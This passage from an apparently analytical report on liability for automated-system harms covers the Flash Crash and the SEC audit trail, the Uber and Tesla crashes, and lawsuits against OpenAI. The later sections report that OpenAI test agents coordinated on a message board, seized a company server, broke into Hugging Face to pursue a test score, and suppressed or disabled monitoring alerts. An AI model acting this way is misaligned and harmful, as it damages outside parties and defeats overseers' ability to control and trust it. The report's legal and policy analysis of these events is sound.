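The E-mini records were much better, because all E-mini trading took place on one exchange. The exchange's data gave times only to the nearest second, but it included each trade's place in the sequence and the buyer's and seller's accounts.

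### Complete records, disputed cause

Good records did settle some arguments. Nanex, a market-data company, claimed that the large seller had never submitted orders that would execute immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen studied that seller's trading and found that half of its orders were market orders, which execute immediately. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes this dispute and several other studies, which still differ on what turned an ordinary bad day into a crash.

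The agencies attributed the crash to a very large, fast sale in a market already short of buyers. The sale's size and timing support this explanation, since it produced the year's largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position and began about ten minutes before the steepest fall. But the preliminary report notes that the same trader and others had made hedging sales of similar size before. The seller also accounted for only about 9 per cent of trading while it was active. WatersTechnology's *Sharing the Flash Crash Pain* describes a conference later in 2010 where most of the professionals doubted that one order could have caused the crash. Kyle responds that the sale was unusually quick for its size.

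Many people instead blamed the high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues had the account-level record of every E-mini trade over four days, and found that these traders' behaviour did not change when prices fell. The combined holdings of all the short-term intermediaries never exceeded 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Yet in an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that the fast traders appeared to have worsened the fall. Both statements can be true, because a trader who behaves as usual can still make a crash worse. Which one to emphasise depends on whether "cause" means acting unusually or adding to the damage, and more data would not settle that.

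In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with fraud and market manipulation. They accused him of spoofing, or misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. On 6 May 2010 his program kept large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that few could be filled. According to the government, these orders at times made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders waiting in the E-mini market and helped create the imbalance that led to the crash.

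Sarao switched the program off at about 2:40, shortly before the steepest fall, and he had used it on other days without causing a crash. Both facts count against giving him a large share of the blame. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined every E-mini order by the millisecond, including orders that never led to a trade, and concluded that his spoofing was highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They found the agencies' original explanation consistent with the data. A small contribution is harder to rule out, since his misleading sell orders may have driven some buyers away earlier in the afternoon.

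Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. Neither offence required proof that he had caused the crash, so the court could hold him accountable while economists still disagreed about whether he had.

His case also shows that a record that is complete for one purpose can be useless for another. The data that Kirilenko and colleagues used covered every trade, but it left out a spoofer's cancelled orders because they never became trades. An AI agent's log could have the same weakness if it recorded only successful commands.

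Even with every order on file, nobody can rerun 6 May without Sarao or without the large sale. Investigators of an AI incident can change one condition and run the agent again, if the developer has kept the model version and the inputs. This would work best for a single agent. When many agents react to one another, as OpenAI's did on their message board, small differences in timing can change what follows, and the investigators are closer to the position of the economists, who could not test a cause by removing it.

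### How the Consolidated Audit Trail works

The SEC proposed a remedy within three weeks of the crash and adopted it in July 2012 as Rule 613. The rule required the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central record of every order for US-listed shares and options from the moment a customer places it. Each report gives the time, what happened to the order and a code for the reporting firm. The broker that first receives the order also reports a code for the customer.

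In this invented and simplified example, a customer asks a broker to sell 1,000 shares:

| Time | Firm reporting | Event | Firm's order number | Linking code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.120 | Broker A | Accepts the order | A-17 | Customer C-88 |
| 10:00:00.180 | Broker A | Sends it to Exchange B | A-17 | Route R-5 |
| 10:00:00.182 | Exchange B | Receives it from Broker A | B-902 | Route R-5 |
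| 10:00:00.190 | Exchange B | Sells 600 shares | B-902 | |
| 10:00:04.000 | Exchange B | Cancels the other 400 at the broker's request | B-902 | |

The exchange doesn't know who the customer is. The central database connects B-902 to A-17 through the shared route code, and A-17 to customer C-88. If that customer also trades through another broker, the same customer code should appear there, so a regulator can see both sets of orders together. The record also includes the 400 cancelled shares, which would help in a spoofing case.

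The SEC first wanted firms to report in real time and to identify each order by a single number throughout its life. After the industry objected, the SEC let firms keep their own numbers as long as the database could link them, and gave firms until 8 a.m. on the next trading day to report.

The audit trail covers shares and options, which the SEC regulates, but not futures, a surprising gap given its origin. If the events of 6 May 2010 happened again, the trail would include neither the sale of 75,000 E-mini futures nor Sarao's orders. Regulators would see the fall spread through the stock market much sooner than they did then, but would still have to combine that record with data from the futures exchange.

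### Delay, cost and lawsuits

The exchanges and FINRA submitted their plan for the trail in 2014, and the SEC approved it in 2016. After further delays, the SEC proposed in 2019 that if the exchanges and FINRA missed a series of deadlines running to December 2022, they could recover less in fees from brokers. Some of the hardest work remains unfinished. Learn Laws' *SEC Extends Temporary Exemptive Relief for CAT NMS Plan Requirements* (2026) reports that brokers have until January 2028, more than 17 years after the crash, to meet certain duties to link customers' orders with the orders brokers place on their behalf.

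The trail also costs far more than planned. According to Mondaq's *The CAT’s Ninth Life*, the SEC estimated in 2016 that it would cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but by 2025 the annual cost was over $248 million. Much of the increase came from growth in trading, because the database has to store and link every extra order. Cost cuts brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million, still nearly three times the 2016 estimate.

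Brokers and exchanges have fought over who pays for the audit trail. In 2023 the SEC approved a scheme that split the audit trail's cost for each trade equally between the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. The large trading firm Citadel Securities and a trade group challenged it. A federal appeals court struck the scheme down in July 2025, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*.

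The ruling left the audit trail without a secure income. The *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025) of CAT LLC, the company that runs the trail, assumes no revenue and shows a $119 million reserve running out by the end of September 2026. The SEC then approved a two-year interim scheme that again divides the cost into thirds.

The other dispute is about privacy. The original plan would have put investors' names and other personal details in the same system as their trades, which would have attracted thieves. In 2024 the New Civil Liberties Alliance, a legal advocacy group, sued the SEC on behalf of investors, arguing that collecting everyone's trading records without suspicion of wrongdoing was unconstitutional. The SEC has since ended the reporting of personally identifiable information. Regulators can still follow a customer's code through the trail, but they have to get the name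 from elsewhere, such as the customer's broker. This extra step in an investigation seems justified because it keeps millions of names out of one database.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613 and run the trail itself, with money from Congress. Firms would report much the same data. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* explains that the SEC still considers the trail necessary but thinks that joint ownership by 29 exchanges and other self-regulatory bodies has made it hard to manage. The public can comment on the proposal for 60 days after its official publication. Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* reported in August that changes were unlikely before late 2027.

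Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether the trail has been worth the money. Gensler (2023), in *Statement On CAT Funding*, credited it with helping the SEC's report on the 2021 surge in GameStop shares. CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool* mentions its use in prosecuting an alleged $47 million trading scheme. These results are useful, but they don't show how quickly regulators could explain another crash.

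### What an audit trail for AI agents could copy

Linked identifiers would help most, because they could connect the cloud company's records with the grid company's in the hypothetical blackout. Rule 613 suggests that the companies would not need to share one numbering system. The contractor's software could attach a code to each breaker command, and both the contractor and the grid company would log that code. The contractor would also record which model session produced the command, so investigators could trace it from the breaker to the session. This is less ambitious than giving every agent a verified digital identity, but it still depends on the contractor keeping honest records.

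Synchronised clocks are cheap by comparison, and unsynchronised ones can badly mislead investigators. If the grid company's clock was two minutes slow, its log would show the first breaker opening two minutes before the agent sent the command. The contractor could then argue that something else caused the blackout.

The SEC's proposal would require firms to keep their records for at least three years, compared with Anthropic's 30-day default for conversations. AI companies could not simply copy the longer period, because an agent's session may contain a patient's medical history, while a share order is a few standard fields. One compromise would be to keep times, account codes and a list of the agent's actions for years, but the text for a much shorter time. The companies could hold these records themselves and answer queries through one official contact point, so that victims would not have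 to guess which provider to ask and nobody would have to create another enormous database.

Other parts of the system depend on conditions that AI lacks. Nobody can trade on a US exchange except through a licensed broker, so the SEC knows which firms must report and can punish those that don't. But anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight agent without asking permission. A reporting rule could bind the large hosting companies, which would cover many careless deployers and some attackers, but the most determined attackers would have good reason to go elsewhere.

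The SEC also has authority over the whole US stock market. The blackout might involve an American model on a server in Ireland, used by a contractor in India to work on a grid in Kenya, and no single regulator could order all four companies to keep compatible records. Even within one country, an audit trail can easily stop where an agency's authority ends, as it did with the missing futures data.

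The long delay may be the strongest reason to start early. The SEC already had authority over the companies involved, but the first brokers did not begin reporting until 2020. If governments wait for an AI disaster before agreeing on a common record format, investigators of that disaster, and probably of the next one, will have to work with whatever records each company kept.

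## Self-driving car crashes: blame between driver and developer

After a fatal crash involving a self-driving car, police can usually identify the car, its driver and the company behind the software within hours. The car's computers also record much of what the system detected. Most of the argument is therefore about how to divide the fault between the driver and the developer. Prosecutors charged only the driver after a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, whereas a jury assigned a third of the fault to Tesla after a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, and awarded $243 million against it.

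### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car, a Volvo, ran Uber's experimental self-driving software. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates the causes of accidents but does not assign legal blame.

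| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Software reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | Software reclassifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Software reclassifies her as an unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it |
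| 1.2 | Software detects a bicycle directly in the car's path, and a one-second delay on braking begins |
| 0.2 | Alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this, because it trained its safety drivers to expect it.

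Uber had added the one-second delay to stop the car braking violently at false alarms. Vasquez got no warning during that second. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. By then it was too late to prevent it, so the software did not brake hard.

The Volvo's own emergency braking was off because its radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. The braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result, but in a British research firm's track test, the same car model also avoided a dummy or slowed considerably.

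Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's data showed no such activity. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

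Either an attentive driver or working emergency brakes would probably have saved Herzberg, and Uber was responsible for how both safeguards were set up. About five months before the crash, it had cut the staff in each test car from two to one. It filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Its self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager.

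The NTSB also cited research on automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. A more reliable system can make complacency worse, because its supervisor sees fewer failures.

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, added that "the sequence of events was predictable except for the exact time and place". Uber had enough foresight to be blamed under Thompson's "should have known" standard, since it knew that its drivers used phones and that pedestrians crossed mid-block.

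### Who answered for Herzberg's death

Local prosecutors in Maricopa County had previously worked with Uber, so they asked neighbouring Yavapai County to decide on charges. In a March 2019 letter, the Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part (Polk, 2019). She gave no further explanation, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) pointed out.

It is therefore unclear whether Polk thought the evidence against Uber was weak or the criminal law was poorly suited to the case. The law may well have been an obstacle, because to convict a company over a death, prosecutors generally have to connect the crime to particular people in it. That is difficult when one team set the braking delay and another cut the staff. Polk also made her decision eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber's safety management.

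Polk recommended further investigation of Vasquez, according to Fortune (2019). KNAU's *Arizona Prosecutor Says Uber Not Criminally Liable in Crash* (2019) reports that Polk sent the case back to the Phoenix area. Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

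Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash and ended its testing in Arizona, where the governor had already suspended its permission. Because Uber settled and prosecutors didn't charge it, no court decided how much of the fault was Uber's.

### The Key Largo verdict

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at more than 60 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. According to Quimbee's case summary *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc.*, Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two pedestrians.

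Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* gives the damages:

| Award | Total | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for the victims' losses | About $129 million | About $43 million |
| Punitive damages, meant to punish and deter | $200 million | $200 million |
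| Total | About $329 million | About $243 million |

The fault percentages therefore determine less than a fifth of what Tesla owes. If the jury had put only 20 per cent of the fault on Tesla and made the same punitive award, Tesla would have owed about $226 million.

The two sides also fought over the car's record of the crash. Tesla told the plaintiffs that certain data did not exist. According to evidence at the trial, the car had sent the data to Tesla within minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. An independent researcher working with the plaintiffs recovered the deleted copy from the car's computer. In October 2025 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, sanctioned Tesla for what she called "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

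Jurors can learn what a car detected only from its data. After the Tempe crash, Uber gave investigators a large set of records, and the NTSB checked parts of them against the Volvo's separate recorders. In Florida, the plaintiffs depended on the developer for this data until their expert recovered it from the car. Someone harmed by a hosted AI agent would have no device to examine, which makes the tamper-evident logs described earlier more valuable.

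### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The case was still pending on 9 November, when Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, reported Tesla's argument that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash. The plaintiffs say the jury heard enough evidence that the car was defective and that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety, according to Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026).

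Several outside groups have also filed briefs. In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation argues against punitive damages on the ground that the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This argument is weak because a company with a third of the fault can still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. The foundation's other claim, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, is more relevant and depends on the evidence about how Tesla designed and marketed Autopilot.

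The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) warns that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. This concern is reasonable because, in hindsight, a lawyer can nearly always find one more feature that would have prevented a crash. But US courts have long treated industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, not as proof of it. Otherwise, a whole industry could avoid liability by leaving out the same safeguard.

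Florida, Alabama and Georgia argue that very large punitive awards discourage useful innovation. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers answers that such awards encourage companies to make safer products, according to Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026). Either could be true, depending on the size of the award. The states want the court to limit punitive damages to three times the net compensation if it doesn't overturn the verdict. If net compensation means Tesla's own $43 million share, the company's total bill would fall to about $172 million.

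### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a common pattern after accidents with automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, even though that person had little control over the system. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the operators, although a misleading indicator light had led them to think an open valve was closed.

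Tempe fits the pattern only partly. Vasquez was the only person convicted, while the people who designed the braking delay and cut the second staff member were never charged. But she could have braked at any time, and she was breaking a rule she knew, so I think some blame was fair. She had no say, though, in the staffing or the disabled brakes, and nobody stays fully alert for hours while a machine drives well.

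McGee fits less well because he was an ordinary driver using his own car and, Tesla argued, had overridden Autopilot's speed control by pressing the accelerator. The jury gave him most of the fault but did not excuse Tesla. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla's marketing had encouraged his inattention. If so, Tesla's conduct partly caused his mistake, and it makes little sense to treat that mistake as a complete defence for the company.

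The different outcomes may be due more to the type of case than to any difference in blame. A prosecutor must decide separately whether each possible defendant committed a crime, and may charge only the one whose conduct is easiest to prove. Jurors in a civil case can divide fault between several parties. They might have assigned Uber a large share if Herzberg's family had taken the company to trial.

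### How people divide blame in experiments

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, tested how people judge such crashes. A journal published a later version in 2020. In the first of three studies, 786 US participants read short stories about a car with a main driver and a backup driver who could intervene. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In one story the main driver heads towards a pedestrian, the backup does nothing, and the pedestrian dies. Participants rated each driver from 0 to 100 for blame and for causing the death, and the researchers combined the two ratings:

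| Main driver and backup | Main driver's rating | Backup's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 74 | 74 |
| Human and machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine and human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine and machine | 68 | 69 |

People blamed the machine noticeably less when it shared the driving with a human, although it made the same mistake. A second study, with 779 participants, found the same effect. The machine's blame score was 76 when it drove alone and about 60 when it had a human backup. Some participants rated the car's manufacturer instead of the car, so the results have some bearing on how people judge developers.

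The effect appeared only when both drivers were at fault. In a story where the main driver was on a safe course and the backup wrongly swerved into a pedestrian, a machine backup scored 84 and a human backup 87, a negligible difference. Participants also rated humans and machines as equally competent, so lower expectations do not explain their leniency toward the machine. In a third study, where the car had to hit either one person or five, the researchers found no general difference between humans and machines.

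These results support half of Elish's idea. People blame the machine less when a human is present, but they barely blame the human more. A human backup's blame score was 73 when paired with a machine and 74 when paired with another human.

Awad and colleagues think press reaction to an earlier crash shows the same tendency. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck in Florida, killing the car's driver. Rumours spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, though investigators found no evidence of it.

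### What this means for juries

Awad and colleagues expected juries to be too lenient with manufacturers when both the driver and the car make mistakes. They suggested that national safety rules might be needed instead, as they were for ordinary cars. Before the 1960s, people mostly blamed drivers for crashes, so carmakers had little legal reason to build cars that protected the people inside.

The measured effect would be modest if it carried over to a courtroom. If jurors split fault in proportion to the ratings in the table, two human drivers would get 50 per cent each, while a machine with a human backup would get 44 per cent (57 out of 130 points). On $129 million of compensation, that difference would save the developer about $8 million. This estimate is rough because participants rated each driver separately and did not have to divide fault between them.

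The Tesla verdict is some evidence against the prediction of lenient juries. The jurors gave the driver twice Tesla's share of the fault, but still ordered very large punitive damages against the company. But they heard about Tesla's internal records and marketing over the course of a trial, whereas the survey participants read a few sentences alone at a computer. This is also only one verdict, and lawyers tend to take their strongest cases to trial. The survey data dates from 2017, before the Tempe crash, and people may have become more suspicious of self-driving cars since then.

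Awad and colleagues suspected that the pattern extends beyond cars but did not test this. If it applies to AI agents, a company could reduce its share of the blame by adding a human who approves the agent's actions but cannot check them properly. In the hypothetical blackout, suppose the contractor had required an employee to approve every breaker command, and the agent sent her 200 requests an hour, leaving her 18 seconds for each. A jury that heard only that she clicked "approve" might blame her heavily, so the victims' lawyers should show what was on her screen, how often other employees approved requests without reading them, and whether the contractor knew.

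## Lawsuits that seek to hold OpenAI responsible

The Key Largo jury could divide the fault between a driver and a company. But no human steered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so a court would have to decide whether OpenAI is responsible for an act that nobody there ordered. Two lawsuits in San Francisco Superior Court raise this question. Neither depends on attribution, because OpenAI has admitted that the agents were its.

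### The two complaints

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, was the first to sue OpenAI, on 29 September 2026. CNBC reported that the case appears to be the first public attempt to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. Both complaints use the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Both name OpenAI Group PBC, the company, and the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls it.

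| | LASST | California |
|---|---|---|
| Legal claims | Unfair competition, resting mainly on the state's anti-hacking law | Unfair competition and public nuisance |
| Main allegations | OpenAI ran hacking tests without its usual cyber safeguards, and about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and misled the public about safety |
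| Remedy sought | Injunction and legal fees | Injunction, civil penalties, restitution and surrender of profits |
| OpenAI's answer | "Completely without merit" | The suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major laboratory has found |

In mid-November no court had yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke California law, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

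LASST's claim is indirect because the obvious plaintiff, Hugging Face, has not sued. California's anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, lets a computer's owner sue an intruder, but LASST owns none of the computers involved. LASST instead relies on the Unfair Competition Law, which lets anyone who has lost money or property through an unlawful business practice ask a court to stop it. LASST argues that the hacking was such a practice. It says its staff diverted "dozens of hours of work" to briefing regulators, civil society and the public about the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST doesn't ask for damages because private plaintiffs cannot get them under this law.

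OpenAI may well challenge that claimed loss first. In 2023 California's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna on a similar basis. It held that an organisation can count as a loss the staff time it spends responding to a practice that threatens its existing mission, but not the time it spends preparing the lawsuit. This ruling helps LASST, but OpenAI could still reply that a group founded to work on the legal side of AI safety loses nothing by spending time on an AI safety incident.

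Bonta does not need to show a loss, because the law lets the attorney general sue on the public's behalf. His complaint covers much more than the Hugging Face hack. In it, he says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK. Bonta calls these "80 known incidents", which does not mean 80 confirmed attacks on outsiders. He also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

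California is seeking a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on how violations are counted. The two defendants would owe $400,000 between them if each of the 80 incidents is a violation, or $3.5 million if each of the 700 agents is. California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person a company misled, so if a court found that OpenAI had deceived a million customers about its safety practices, the total could in theory reach $5 billion.

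The deception claim may therefore be the most dangerous for OpenAI, although it has the least to do with hacking. It is also legally simpler because OpenAI's own staff made the statements about safety, so the court would not have to decide what an agent knew or intended. The state would still have to show which statements were misleading and why.

The nuisance claim is less certain. A public nuisance has to affect a community or a considerable number of people, and the July intrusion harmed one company. California answers that unsafe testing puts businesses, public institutions and internet users at risk, and that this risk outweighs the testing's social value. A 2017 appeals court decision helps the state. It upheld a nuisance ruling against three companies over the promotion of lead paint for homes, partly because the promoters had known the paint was dangerous. But the paint was already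 in many thousands of homes, whereas much of the harm California fears from OpenAI's agents has not happened.

The two injunctions would also work differently. LASST wants the court to forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, including through its agents. OpenAI could obey that order in good faith and still have another incident like the one at Hugging Face, because nobody at the company knew about that one while it was happening. The order California wants would require monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). California's order seems more useful because a judge could check OpenAI's compliance before anything went wrong.

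Other officials are investigating too. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes several states' joint demand for answers, and the Federal Trade Commission has confirmed a wider inquiry into AI companies.

### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

Laws against hacking generally punish people who intended to gain access. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers those who "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, points out that Congress had humans in mind when it wrote the law (Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*). California's law covers anyone who "knowingly" accesses a computer or causes one to be accessed. OpenAI could therefore break it without any employee accessing Hugging Face's servers,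 but only if someone knowingly caused the access.

LASST quotes a finding that some agents described their own conduct as "out of scope and unethical" in their written reasoning. If an employee had written that during a break-in, a prosecutor would need little other evidence that the employee knew it was wrong. But the law doesn't treat an AI agent as a person whose knowledge can be attributed to the company. LASST therefore also alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*.

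Actual knowledge of the break-in will be hard to prove, because OpenAI seems to have learned of it a week after it ended. Wilful blindness usually requires a person to believe that something is very probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it, so carelessness is not enough. It helps LASST's case that OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, two days after finding that agents had taken over one of its servers. But OpenAI's responders had investigated that takeover and closed the flaws they knew about, so they seem more likely to have misjudged the danger than to have avoided learning about it.

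The problem of many hands makes intent harder for plaintiffs to prove, because the people at OpenAI who knew about the agents' message board were not the ones in charge in July. Courts are often reluctant to combine what different employees knew into one guilty mind. An intent-based law would work much better against a company where an engineer had warned a manager in writing and the manager had told her to stop looking.

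If the hacking claim fails, LASST can still argue that OpenAI acted unfairly, because the Unfair Competition Law also covers unfair practices that are legal. LASST argues that OpenAI makes outsiders bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions. The complaint cites a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence a priority. A judge has more freedom in deciding what is unfair than what is illegal, so the result is harder to predict.

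### What AB 316 changes

A California law in force since 1 January 2026, AB 316, bars defendants from arguing in their defence that an AI "autonomously caused the harm" to a plaintiff. It applies to defendants that "developed, modified, or used" the AI system alleged to have caused the harm.

In the hypothetical blackout, the contractor told the agent to isolate one faulty line, and the agent opened the breakers at forty substations. Under AB 316, the contractor cannot argue that the agent's autonomous decision, rather than its own, caused the blackout. The contractor would be treating the agent like a stranger whose crime breaks the causal link. The firm that fine-tuned the model and the laboratory that trained it cannot make this argument either.

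AB 316 removes a defence but does not create a new kind of liability, so the victims would still have to prove their case. In a negligence case, they would have to prove that the contractor had failed to take reasonable care and that this failure contributed to the blackout. A hacking case would require proof that somebody knew. The words that LASST quotes also do not stop the contractor and the laboratory from blaming each other.

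Courts will have to decide how far the ban extends to arguments that resemble the autonomy defence. Suppose OpenAI says that none of its employees knew the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems. LASST could call this the autonomy defence in different words, and OpenAI would answer that it is denying a fact that LASST has to prove. OpenAI's reading seems better, because if every such denial were barred, AB 316 would impose something close to strict liability, and legislatures normally say so when they intend that. LASST does have a point, though, because if a company could always defeat the claim by showing that no human knew, AB 316 would have little effect in cases that depend on knowledge.

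LASST may also face a smaller difficulty, because AB 316 refers to harm that the AI caused "to the plaintiff". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and LASST then chose to spend its time explaining the incident. OpenAI could argue that its agents did not harm LASST, so the law does not apply. Hugging Face would not have this problem if it sued.

### Proving carelessness

A negligence claim avoids the question of what the agents knew, because it depends on whether OpenAI's people took reasonable care. Weil, writing within days of OpenAI's admission, thought carelessness might be quite difficult to prove.

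Weil thought Hugging Face's best evidence of a breach was OpenAI's decision to relax the models' safeguards, but was not sure that decision was unreasonable. A laboratory can't measure how dangerous a model is if the model refuses to attempt dangerous tasks, so testing with relaxed safeguards has benefits. OpenAI had also trained its models not to behave this way and had restricted their network access.

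The plaintiffs have had a stronger and much narrower argument since August, when OpenAI published its technical report. They can now accept that testing without safeguards was reasonable in principle, but argue that it was unreasonable for OpenAI to restart the tests on 7 July because it did not yet understand how its agents were cooperating.

The main dispute is whether the attack was foreseeable. Bonta's office calls it "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He also notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Those general warnings are weak evidence, since a company can expect such attacks from criminals without expecting one from its own test. The server takeover is much stronger evidence.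 OpenAI can quote Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who told CBS that the attack felt "very weird and unprecedented". But negligence law, like Thompson's standard, usually requires a defendant to foresee only the general kind of harm.

Many victims of a disaster may get no compensation even if a breach is proven. Courts readily recognise a duty not to injure people or damage their property, but are more cautious about purely financial losses. In 2019 California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a gas leak could not sue the gas company in negligence for lost income unless they had also suffered injury or property damage. Hugging Face is better placed than those businesses because the agents entered its systems. After the blackout, a patient's family could sue over a death caused by a failed ventilator, but a shop that lost two days' sales might get nothing.

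The defendant also holds most of the evidence, as Weil points out. Hugging Face, for example, could not have learned of the warning of 27 June from its own logs. In a lawsuit, a plaintiff can demand documents and question employees under oath. An attorney general can demand evidence before suing, as Bonta did when he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. His office says OpenAI has still not answered its detailed questions, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

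Courts sometimes let a jury infer negligence from the accident itself, as when a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient. The accident must be of a kind that rarely happens without negligence, and the defendant must have controlled whatever caused it. OpenAI controlled its own tests, but it could argue that agents can escape a test environment even when a laboratory is careful, citing Anthropic, whose models also reached real systems during security exercises.

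### A bouncer, an employee and an agent

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, the company would be vicariously liable even if it had hired, trained and supervised him perfectly. LASST's complaint makes a similar claim, that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". But the word "agent" is misleading here, because in law an agent is a person who acts on someone else's behalf. Software cannot owe Hugging Face a duty, so it commits no wrong that a court could attribute to OpenAI.

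Weil considers what would happen if legislators changed this. An employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits while doing the job, but usually not for those he commits for reasons of his own. In Weil's example, a nightclub is liable if its bouncer works the door too roughly and breaks a customer's arm, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Weil thinks the Hugging Face agents resemble the rough bouncer, because they used forbidden means to pursue the goal OpenAI had set them, a high test score.

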